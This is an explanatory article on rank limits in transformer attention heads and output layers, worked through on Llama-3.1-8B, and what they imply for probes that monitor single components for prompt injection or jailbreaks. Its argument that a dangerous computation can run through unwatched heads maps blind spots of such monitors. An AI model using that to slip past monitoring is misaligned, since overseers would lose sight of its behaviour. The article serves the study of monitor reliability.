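# Rank limits in attention and output layers, and what they mean for monitoring single components

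## How an attention head works and what its rank is

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, small units called attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another. Each head uses low-rank matrices, which respond to only a small share of the independent directions in the model's internal vectors. The output layer at the end of the network also has a rank limit. The architecture sets these limits, so training cannot remove them. They matter for AI safety because some monitors are designed to infer what a model is doing from the activity of a few heads or a single layer, and such a component may carry too little information, or too mixed a signal, to support the inference.

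### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the input. Each position then has its own running vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The number of entries in the vector is the model width, d_model.

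Each layer has an attention block followed by a feedforward block. The attention block moves information between positions, while the feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads in an attention block run in parallel, and the block sums their outputs.

The running example is Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights. Meta released it in July 2024, according to the *Llama 3.1 8B* model card. It is small and old by current standards, but safety researchers still test monitors on it. The sizes below come from Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and from the configuration file of a compressed copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Both give the same sizes, except that the paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000.

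| Llama-3.1-8B | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Model width (d_model) | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 |
| Head dimension (d_head) | 128 |
| Sets of key and value weights per layer | 8 |
| Neurons in each feedforward block | 14,336 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |

The head dimension is the width divided by the number of heads in each layer, 4,096 / 32 = 128. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total.

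### One head, step by step

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the full computation. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, as a column of d_model numbers. (Before each block the model rescales this vector to a standard size; apart from that scaling factor, the step folds into the weights and changes nothing below.) A head has four matrices of learned weights. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, have d_head rows and d_model columns, and they shrink the vector to d_head numbers:

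```
query   q_i = W_Q x_i
key     k_j = W_K x_j
value   v_j = W_V x_j
```

The query belongs to the position that is receiving information. Keys and values belong to the positions it may receive information from, which are its own and all earlier ones. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

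```
score    s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head
weight   a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),   m = 1 … i
```

Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are longer. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These attention weights say how strongly position i "attends" to each position j. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, with d_model rows and d_head columns, expands the average back to full width:

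```
result   r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j
output   h_i = W_O r_i
```

The model adds h_i to the residual stream at position i, along with the outputs of the other heads in the layer.

Llama-3.1-8B differs from this in that the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of key and value weights. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory when the model generates text. Each group of four heads uses the same W_K and W_V, but each head has its own W_Q and W_O.

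### Where to attend and what to copy

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the dot product gives

```
q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
```

and doing the same for the output gives

```
h_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j
```

The QK matrix, W_QK, determines how strongly one position attends to another. The OV matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies from the position it attends to. Both are square, with d_model rows and columns. In Llama-3.1-8B, each has nearly 17 million entries, all computed from about one million learned weights. Software never multiplies out the full matrices because that would be far slower, but describing a head in terms of them makes it easier to analyse. For example, once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs.

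Elhage and colleagues found a simple case of this division of labour in small models with one attention layer. Their tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) kept "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Some heads partly specialised in repairing such splits. At the token "R", the QK matrix gave a high score to an earlier whole "Ralph", and the OV matrix raised the probability of "alph" as the next token.

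Separating the two matrices also causes errors. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and what it copies from there raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The copied content depends only on "keep", so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. A head would make them even if its matrices had no rank limit.

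### Rank and null space

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. It equals the number of independent rows, and also the number of independent columns. The null space is the set of input vectors that the matrix sends to zero. A toy head with a width of 3 and a head dimension of 2 shows both:

```
       [1 0]
W_O  = [0 1]
       [1 1]

W_V  = [1 0 1]
       [0 1 1]

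                 [1 0 1]
W_OV = W_O W_V = [0 1 1]
                 [1 1 2]
```

The third row of W_OV is the sum of the first two, so only two rows are independent and the rank is 2. The null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1). W_OV maps these vectors to zero, so adding one to an input doesn't change the output. For example, the inputs (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 0) both give (3, 6, 9), so you can't tell from the output alone which one went in. The third number of the output always equals the sum of the other two, so this head can write only to a plane within the three-dimensional space.

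The same reasoning works at any size. W_V reduces the input to d_head numbers, and W_O uses those numbers as weights on its d_head columns and adds the columns up. Every output is therefore a combination of the same d_head columns, so the product W_O W_V has rank at most d_head, whatever values training gives the entries. This limit also applies to W_QK, because W_QᵀW_K is likewise a d_model-by-d_head matrix times a d_head-by-d_model matrix. Llama-3.1-8B encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which inserts a d_head-by-d_head matrix between W_Qᵀ and W_K, but the rank of the product is still at most d_head, which is 128 in this model.

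The rank of a square matrix and the dimension of its null space add up to the matrix's width. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's OV matrix is 4,096 wide and has rank at most 128, so its null space has at least 4,096 − 128 = 3,968 dimensions. The content of an attended position can change along any of those directions without changing what the head copies from it. The 32 heads in a layer share eight value matrices of 128 rows each, so together they can copy from at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at an attended position.

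In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) named the limit on individual heads and traced it to the practice of setting the head dimension to the width divided by the number of heads. This keeps the number of weights constant as designers add heads, but it makes each head narrower. Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio of head dimension to width between about 1/10 and 1/100. In Llama-3.1-8B it is 1/32.

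### From activations to predictions, features and probes

The output layer multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token (128,256 rows by 4,096 columns in Llama-3.1-8B). This produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The matrix has rank at most 4,096, which restricts the distributions the model can produce (the softmax bottleneck). Since the residual stream is a sum of contributions, so are the logits, and a researcher can calculate how much any one head directly added to any token's logit.

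A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text or whether a request is harmful. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with an older finding about word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

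A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find such a direction. The researcher collects activations x from inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. Accuracy on new examples measures how well the activations separate the classes. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information, because a probe only detects a correlation.

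Researchers test whether a component matters for a behaviour by ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing what changes. They can set the output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or its value on a different input. Each choice has drawbacks. Setting the output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

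### Why monitor single components

Component-level monitoring means judging what a model represents, or is about to do, from the activity of one head, neuron or layer. Two recent systems do this with attention heads. *BASIS* (2026) uses attention weights to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page. It computes a ratio from each head's attention and trains sparse probes on the ratios, so the final detector depends on a limited set of identifiable heads. *AISA* (2026) uses the heads' outputs to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It fits a linear classifier to each head and combines the best-performing heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, each classifier has only 128 weights.

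Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe on one head adds only 128 multiplications per token, against roughly eight billion for the model itself. Probes on all 1,024 heads would add less than 0.002%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models set up as monitors, with a tiny fraction of the computation. It recommends using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive check. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 small classifiers at once inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. Their classifiers read features extracted from a layer's activations, not individual heads, but they also reuse activations the model has already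 computed.

The other attraction of probes is that they read the model's internal activations directly. A model's text may omit or misdescribe what led to it, and a monitor given only the text then has no evidence of the actual cause. It is less clear whether this gives probes an advantage beyond using less compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from internal activations.

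### The argument from low rank

The rank limit suggests a reason to distrust monitors of single heads. Elhage and colleagues supply its starting point. They describe the value vector as a bottleneck: it is much smaller than the residual stream, yet everything a head moves between positions has to pass through it. They add that a model sometimes gives a second head the same attention pattern, which lets more information through. Extended to monitoring, the argument has five steps:

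1. Each head has low rank. In Llama-3.1-8B its QK and OV matrices have rank at most 128, in a residual stream of width 4,096.
2. Models must carry more than one head can hold. Text has far more properties and relations worth tracking than a head has dimensions.
3. So information overlaps or spreads over heads. Either several features share overlapping directions within a head (superposition), or several heads each do part of one computation.
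4. So one head's activity does not identify one feature. Different features can produce the same activity, and a feature can be present in the model while leaving little trace in the head under observation.
5. So monitors of single heads raise false alarms and miss cases. An alarm may come from a harmless feature that overlaps with the dangerous one, and a dangerous computation may run mostly through heads that nobody is watching.

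## Rank limits on where a head can attend

A head's QK matrix has rank at most d_head, so the head can produce only some attention patterns. For a text of n tokens, an attention pattern is the n-by-n table A of weights a_ij, in which row i shows how position i divides its attention. The limit is strict if the head has to reproduce a whole table exactly, but much looser if it only has to put most of each row's weight on the right token.

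### The 2020 theorem

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved the basic result for a head as wide as the model (d_head = d_model = d) in which every position can attend to every other. It has two parts:

1. If d is at least n and the n token vectors are linearly independent, then for every table A with positive entries there are weights W_Q and W_K that produce exactly A.
2. If d is smaller than n, there are token vectors and a table A that no choice of weights can produce.

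The proof of the first part constructs the weights. Put the token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Because they are linearly independent, X has a left inverse X⁺, a matrix with X⁺X = I. Now set W_Q = M_Q X⁺ and W_K = M_K X⁺, where M_Q and M_K are matrices with d rows and n columns that remain to be chosen. The query at position i is then column i of M_Q, the key at position j is column j of M_K, and the table of all dot products is M_Qᵀ M_K. Since d is at least n, this product can equal any n-by-n matrix, so choose

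```
M_Qᵀ M_K = √d · log A      (logarithm of each entry)
```

The head divides by √d and exponentiates, which returns the entries of A. Each row already sums to one, so the softmax's normalisation leaves the entries unchanged. The entries of A must be positive because zero has no logarithm.

For the second part, the published proof gives a single counterexample with d = 1 and n = 2, in which the two token "vectors" are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever W_Q is, so both of its scores are zero and it must split its attention evenly. The head therefore cannot produce a table whose second row is (0.75, 0.25). The counterexample is valid, but it depends on the width of the model as much as on the head, because no head of any kind could attend unevenly from a zero vector. In real models the width is far larger than d_head, and the relevant case is a narrow head reading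 linearly independent token vectors.

Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences within a row matter. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) uses this fact to lower the relevant key dimension by one in its analysis of fine-tuning, and the same reduction applies here. For a positive attention table A, subtracting each row's average from log A gives a matrix C that produces the same pattern. The columns of C add up to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1, and a head of dimension n − 1 is enough for every positive table. Subtracting row averages from a head's scores cannot raise their rank above d_head, so the head cannot produce any table for which C has a higher rank than that. For a table picked at random, C has rank n − 1.

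In Llama-3.1-8B, d_head is 128, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so about half of the table is blank. In a text of 258 tokens, the last 129 positions can all attend to the first 130 tokens. Producing any arbitrary pattern on that block takes 129 dimensions, one more than a head has. In texts of 258 tokens (roughly 200 words) or more, there are therefore patterns that no head in the model could produce with any weights.

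The theorem is limited because it lets the weights depend on the input. For each text there are weights that give the desired pattern, but a trained head has to use the same weights on every text. The theorem also concerns only one head at a time. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) point out in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* that it implies nothing about what a layer of many low-rank heads can compute.

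### The experiments of 2020

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested their idea on BERT-Large, a 24-layer transformer from 2018 with a width of 1,024. Most of its training used sequences of 128 tokens. They varied the number of heads but kept the total at 336 million weights, so each head became narrower as they added more. SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions about a paragraph, and MNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another.

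| Heads | Head dimension | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

Performance fell by only about half a point as the head dimension dropped below the sequence length. The reported spread is around 0.1 on SQuAD and 0.2 to 0.4 on MNLI. Another model had a width of 512 and 32 heads, each with a fixed dimension of 128. With 319 million weights, it scored 90.95 on SQuAD and 84.9 on MNLI, slightly better than the usual BERT-Large, which has 16 heads and a width of 1,024.

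Their other test used LM1B, a one-billion-word language-modelling benchmark, with six-layer models and inputs of up to 256 tokens. Under the usual scaling, models of width 256 got worse with more than 16 heads. With the head dimension fixed at 32, more heads kept helping, and models of width 256 beat ordinary models of width 512.

These results support using wider heads, but they do not support the sequence length as the threshold for head dimension. The successful LM1B models had a head dimension of 32, an eighth of the sequence length. The BERT runs are also hard to reconcile with a threshold at 128. With eight heads and a width of 512, raising the head dimension from 64 to 128 improved the SQuAD score by only 0.09 points, while raising it from 128 to 256 added 0.73. The theorem does not explain any gain above 128. The extra weights may explain part of it, since the model grew from 168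 to 218 million parameters.

Designers did not adopt the recommendation to match the head dimension to the sequence length. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) surveys well-known models and lists a head dimension of 64 for the original 2017 transformer, which had a width of 512, and 128 for Gopher, a 2021 model with a width of 16,384.

### Picking one token takes two dimensions

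A head can be useful without reproducing a table exactly, but its rank can still limit which tokens it attends to most. Suppose each of three tokens must attend most to itself. With d_head = 1, queries and keys are single numbers and the score is their product. If a query is positive, the largest key gets the highest score. If it is negative, the smallest key does, and if it is zero, all three tie. The token with the middle key therefore cannot attend most to itself.

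With d_head = 2 the problem disappears for any number of tokens. Place the keys at equal distances around a circle, and let each query point in the direction of its own token's key, with length c (which absorbs the division by √d_head):

```
key     k_j  = (cos θ_j, sin θ_j),   θ_j = 2πj/n
query   q_i  = c · k_i
score   s_ij = c · cos(θ_i − θ_j)
gap     s_ii − s_i,i+1 = c · (1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ 2π²c / n²
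```

Every token now gives its highest score to itself. If a query points at another token's key instead, it attends most to that token, so two dimensions are enough for each position to pick any single target. In general, a query can score one key above all the others only if that key is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the keys. In one dimension that shape is a line segment with two corners, while in two dimensions keys placed on a circle can form a polygon with a corner for every token.

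The difficulty is the shrinking gap between the right token and its neighbours. To keep the attention weight on the right token at 90%, the scale c has to grow in proportion to n²:

| Tokens n | Gap when c = 1 | c needed for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 1,465 |
| 1,000 | 0.000020 | about 146,000 |

In addition to the problem of large weights, neighbouring keys become almost identical, so a small error in a query sends the attention to the wrong token. Extra dimensions help with both problems. A space of a hundred or more dimensions can hold a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other. With keys along such directions, the right token scores about c and every other token scores close to zero, so the gap hardly depends on n. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) uses such keys in a proof about which tokens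 a model can safely drop from memory. The exponential in the softmax amplifies the gap so that a query's own group of keys receives almost all the attention.

A head can therefore pick a target with low rank, although reproducing an exact pattern requires high rank. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) quantifies this difference in a more constrained setting, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank correction to a model's existing weights. For one specially constructed family of patterns, matching the finite scores exactly requires a correction of rank k. If the scores may grow until the softmax saturates, a correction of rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ can come arbitrarily close to the same limiting pattern. For k = 9, the rank falls from 9 to 6, a much smaller reduction than on the circle.

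### Sparse patterns

Sparse patterns, in which each token attends to a few others, fall between one target per row and an arbitrary table. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that the head dimension required for such patterns grows only logarithmically with sequence length. They reversed the set-up of the 2020 theorem by fixing the head's weights and varying the input to produce different patterns. This is closer to a trained model, whose weights don't change between texts.

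The theorem covers tables with at most k nonzero entries in each row and column, where the nonzero entries in a row differ by at most a factor γ. It allows two kinds of error. Each entry that should be zero may be up to ε₁ times as large as the nonzero entries in its row, and the ratios between nonzero entries may be off by a factor of up to exp(ε₂). One set of weights then works for all such tables if

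```
d_head ≥ 32 · (k/ε₂)² · max(log γ − log ε₁ + ε₂, 1)² · (2 log n + log(n−1) + log 2)
```

The proof factors the table of desired scores into long query and key vectors, then shortens them with a random projection. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves the dot products among many vectors, and the number of dimensions it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors. The result also holds when tokens can attend only backwards.

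The constants in the formula are large. For 512 tokens with one target each, ε₁ = 0.15 and ε₂ = 1.41, it gives about 3,400 dimensions, far more than the number of tokens. Likhosherstov and colleagues found that fewer are enough in simulations with between 512 and 3,072 tokens. The smallest dimension that worked grew logarithmically with the number of tokens in all 12 parameter settings they tried. In one example with the values above, 300 dimensions were enough, which is still more than twice the head dimension of Llama-3.1-8B.

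The bound also depends on the error allowance, ε₁. With ε₁ = 0.15, each wrong token may receive up to 15% as much weight as the target, so 511 wrong tokens could together take most of the attention. To keep nearly all the weight on the target, ε₁ must shrink in proportion to 1/n, and the bound then grows with the cube of log n, which is still slow. But the theorem also assumes that the token vectors already encode the desired pattern in a form the head can read. In a trained model, the earlier layers would have to supply that encoding.

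### Rank of the scores, rank of the pattern and rank collapse

An attention pattern can have high rank even when the QK matrix has low rank. On the circle, the table of scores has rank 2, but as c grows, the pattern approaches the identity matrix, which has rank n. The exponential acts on each entry separately, which can raise the rank from 2 to n.

Some transformer variants restrict the attention pattern itself. Standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Kernel attention avoids this by replacing the exponential of the score with a dot product between two lists of r features, one computed from the query token and the other from the key token. The matrix of unnormalised weights then has rank at most r. This is much harsher than a rank limit on the scores before softmax applies its exponential, as Opazo (2026) showed with a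 simple task in *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention*. Each token is a string of m bits, and the overlap of two tokens is the number of places where both have a 1. For each token, the model must output its smallest overlap with any token in the sequence.

One feature is enough for sequences of two tokens, but for three tokens, a single head with nonnegative kernel weights and a linear readout needs a number of features exponential in m. Suppose token y has no overlap with token x, and token z has an overlap of three with x. For x, the right answers on the sequences (x, y, y), (x, z, z) and (x, y, z) are then 0, 3 and 0. The head's output is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. Before the division, the sums for (x, y, y) and (x, z, z) add up to exactly twice the sum for (x, y, z), so all three answers can be right to within one half only if y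 gets more than twice the weight of z. Chaining such comparisons doubles the required ratio at each step, which leads to weight ratios exponential in m. A kernel with few features cannot produce such large ratios for many different queries at once. With 168-bit tokens, the head needs at least 32,768 features.

Softmax attention solves the same three-token task with scores of rank m. This shows how much the exponential adds, but not that narrow heads are sufficient, because m is the full length of a token here. Opazo also extends the exponential bound to any fixed number of heads H, on sequences of H + 2 tokens. The bounds depend on the restricted readout, since a single feature is enough if the model can decode the head's output in any way, with unlimited precision.

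Rank collapse is a separate phenomenon. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without feedforward blocks or a residual stream. Because attention averages over positions, the token vectors in such a network become more alike with every layer, until the matrix of token vectors has rank one. They proved that the vectors' distance from being identical is roughly cubed at each layer once it is small. Leaving out constants, a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

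Real transformers avoid rank collapse because the residual stream preserves earlier content. Dong and colleagues found that skip connections, which carry that content past each layer, were the main protection in the architectures they tested, and that feedforward blocks also slowed the collapse. The head dimension affects their bound only through a constant, and heads with full-rank matrices would collapse too, so rank collapse is not evidence for the low-rank bottleneck. That bottleneck is present in each head at every depth, and skip connections do not remove it.

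### Finding the nearest neighbour

The best evidence that head rank matters comes from a task by Amsel and colleagues that requires comparing whole vectors. Given N points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and another point y, the task is to find which of the N points is closest to y. This is an idealised form of searching a text for the entry that best matches a query.

One full-rank head can find the point closest to a query and copy it to the output. For unit vectors x and y, the squared distance is 2 − 2x·y, so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product with the query. Setting W_QK to a large multiple of the identity matrix makes the softmax put almost all of its weight on that point, and setting W_OV to the identity copies it to the output. The same weights work for any number of points.

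Low-rank heads do badly even with N = 2. Amsel and colleagues consider a layer of H heads, each of which sees the two candidate points only through r dimensions. They make the heads more powerful than real ones in every other respect. A head may use any rule to turn what it sees into attention weights, and its OV matrix may have full rank. The two candidates are at right angles to each other and otherwise random. Let ε be the average squared error. The theorem has two regimes:

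- For very small errors (ε of order 1/d or below), the layer needs more than about 2^(d − (r+1)·log₂(2d/r)) heads.
- For larger errors in high dimensions, it needs at least on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads, leaving out constants in the exponent.

If the points filled all 4,096 dimensions of the Llama-3.1-8B residual stream, the first formula would give about 2^3322 heads of dimension 128, up to an unspecified constant, compared with the 32 heads in each layer of that model. The first bound gives no useful limit once r reaches half of d, but a second theorem covers that range using a more complicated target, which combines about 2d² nearest-neighbour problems. Attention with 2d² + 2 full-rank heads can approximate this target. With heads of rank r, the error stays above a fixed level unless the number of heads or the size of their output weights grows exponentially in d − r.

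The proof uses symmetry. With two candidates x₁ and x₂, the answer depends only on the sign of (x₁ − x₂)·y. This is a step function, and approximating its sharp jump takes many high-frequency components. Since the task treats all directions alike, these components are spread evenly over all directions. A head that uses only r directions can match only a small fraction of the components at each frequency, and adding heads increases that fraction slowly.

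Under these bounds, low-rank heads can still do the task if there are enough of them. For a fixed error ε, roughly d^(2/ε²) random rank-one heads are sufficient. This number is polynomial in d, but for an error of 0.1 it is already about d^200.

Depth helps more than extra heads, at least for short inputs. A random rank-one head picks the right one of two candidates slightly more often than chance, with an advantage of order 1/√d. A majority vote over many such heads is almost always right, and a second layer can count the votes and look up the winner. Amsel and colleagues proved that two layers of rank-one heads succeed this way with on the order of d³/ε² heads. The construction attaches a label to each candidate so that the second layer can tell the votes apart. It works for N = 2, and they expect any extension to need a larger model as N grows. They conjecture that no low-rank transformer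 of fixed size, however deep, solves the task for every N.

To test this, they trained complete transformers, including feedforward blocks, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the models had to output the farthest point rather than the nearest, because each point's nearest neighbour would be itself. With one layer, full rank was necessary and sufficient, and even 128 heads of dimension 32 failed. Adding layers narrowed the gap between low-rank and full-rank models but did not close it. The best low-rank model had five layers and, by their count, 80 times as many attention weights as the simplest full-rank model, yet did no better.

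The 2024 version of the paper reports that the one-layer full-rank models learned QK matrices that were nearly a negative multiple of the identity, as the theory predicts for the farthest-point version. In two-layer models, Amsel and colleagues found that low-rank heads became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-rank heads stayed accurate. Attaching labels to the inputs greatly improved low-rank models with three layers but did not help those with one, which fits the voting construction.

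### In-context regression and full-rank alternatives

Narrow heads also fail at in-context regression. The prompt contains pairs of a random vector x and the number w·x, where w is a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must infer w from the examples and predict w·x for a new x. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with eight heads on this task and varied the width. The models became accurate only once the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of x.

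A single head as wide as the model avoids the limit, but its QK matrix needs many more weights than an ordinary head's. Kuang and colleagues replaced the low-rank product W_QᵀW_K with structured matrices, which have high rank but relatively few independent entries. One type, Block Tensor Train, multiplies two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed reordering of coordinates between them. Each block is small, but the reordering lets every output depend on every input. At a width of 256, a full matrix has 65,536 entries, and an ordinary head of dimension 32 has 16,384 query and key weights. The smallest Block Tensor Train version has 8,192 weights and can reach the full rank of 256.

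Another type, Multi-Level Low Rank, sums a low-rank matrix over the full width and low-rank blocks for each half, each quarter and so on. For example, splitting a budget of 32 dimensions equally over four levels, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 blocks, gives each of the 15 blocks a rank of up to 8, so the total rank can reach 8 × 15 = 120.

In one comparison, standard attention with eight heads had not learned the task even at a width of 512, where each head has dimension 64. One full-rank head learned it at 512, and eight Block Tensor Train heads learned it at 256. Both structured types also had lower error than standard attention for the same training compute. Block Tensor Train heads save weights, but comparing one pair of tokens takes about as many multiplications as the model's width, instead of d_head.

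Wider heads are not always better. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye et al., 2026) describes a graph problem that two narrow heads can solve but one head cannot, whatever its width. In the paper's experiments, training reliably found one-head solutions for directed graphs without cycles, while graphs with cycles needed two heads. A wide head may also do little of the computation itself. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu et al., 2026) shows that one head can memorise the entire input if the embedding dimension is of the order of the sequence length, and the feedforward block then does all of the approximation.

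How much of this carries over to text is uncertain. Random points on a sphere use every dimension equally, and the proofs of Amsel and colleagues depend on that symmetry. Language lacks it, and a head that matches a pronoun to a name may need only a few directions. Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck. They did improve small language models with structured matrices, but in a different way, by using more dimensions to compare nearby tokens than distant ones.

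The second step of the argument about monitoring, that models must carry more information than one head can hold, is therefore only partly supported on the QK side. A head of dimension 128 cannot fully compare two vectors of width 4,096, so a model that needed such comparisons would have to combine many heads or several layers. But the experiments on language models do not show that predicting text requires full comparisons.

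## Superposition and the number of relations a layer can store

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A head's rank alone therefore doesn't determine how many features the head can carry or how many attention targets a layer can store. Those numbers also depend on how many features are active at once and how much error later layers can tolerate.

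### Overlapping directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n feature values. The network compresses it to d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

```
hidden   h  = W x
output   x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)        ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)
```

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. Before the bias b and the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

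```
W_i · h = |W_i|² x_i  +  Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j
```

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the error that other active features add because their directions are not at right angles to W_i. By the paper's definition, a representation is in superposition if the n-by-n matrix WᵀW has no inverse. Its rank is at most d, so this is always true when more than d features have directions. (The test has to leave out features that the network drops altogether, because their zero columns would also remove the inverse.)

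In the experiments, each feature was zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on important features. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, and placed them at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

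Two equally important features in one dimension show why sparsity matters. The network can keep one feature and replace the other by its average, or it can use W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. In the second case the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected squared errors are easy to work out:

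| Chance that a feature is active | Drop one feature | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing the dimension is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting of this problem and found a sharp boundary between dropping the extra feature and storing it in superposition.

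The ReLU is essential. Without it, the input (1, 0) produces the output (1, −1), so the second reading is wrong even though only one feature is active. For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues give a loss with two parts:

```
Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)²  +  Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²
```

Here I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as they interfere. With two equally important features in one dimension, the lowest possible total over all choices of W is 1, which the network can reach by dropping one feature. The ReLU changes the balance by setting negative readings to zero, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. A negative bias also removes small positive interference. Large positive overlaps remain harmful because they make an absent feature look present.

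The paper warns that the neat geometry may be specific to this toy model. A later analysis, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), describes a gradual transition when all features are equally important. When the network represents at most d features, they can all be at right angles. When it represents more than d, some must overlap, and others may still not be represented. In the last phase, the network represents all n features.

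### How much noise overlap adds

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d. If k other features are active at strength 1, their contributions to a reading have random signs and partly cancel, so the total noise is about √k · 1/√d = √(k/d). With k = 16, this is 0.35 in 128 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096.

Suppose a detector marks a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 8% of inactive features (roughly 790 out of 10,000) cross that threshold in 128 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise would have to reach eight standard deviations to cross it, which practically never happens.

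Each of the 128 numbers in the value vector of a Llama-3.1-8B head is a reading of the full residual stream, so a head devoted to 128 chosen features could read each with noise of about 0.06. The higher figure of 0.35 applies if the head has to pass on thousands of features and a later component has to separate them again.

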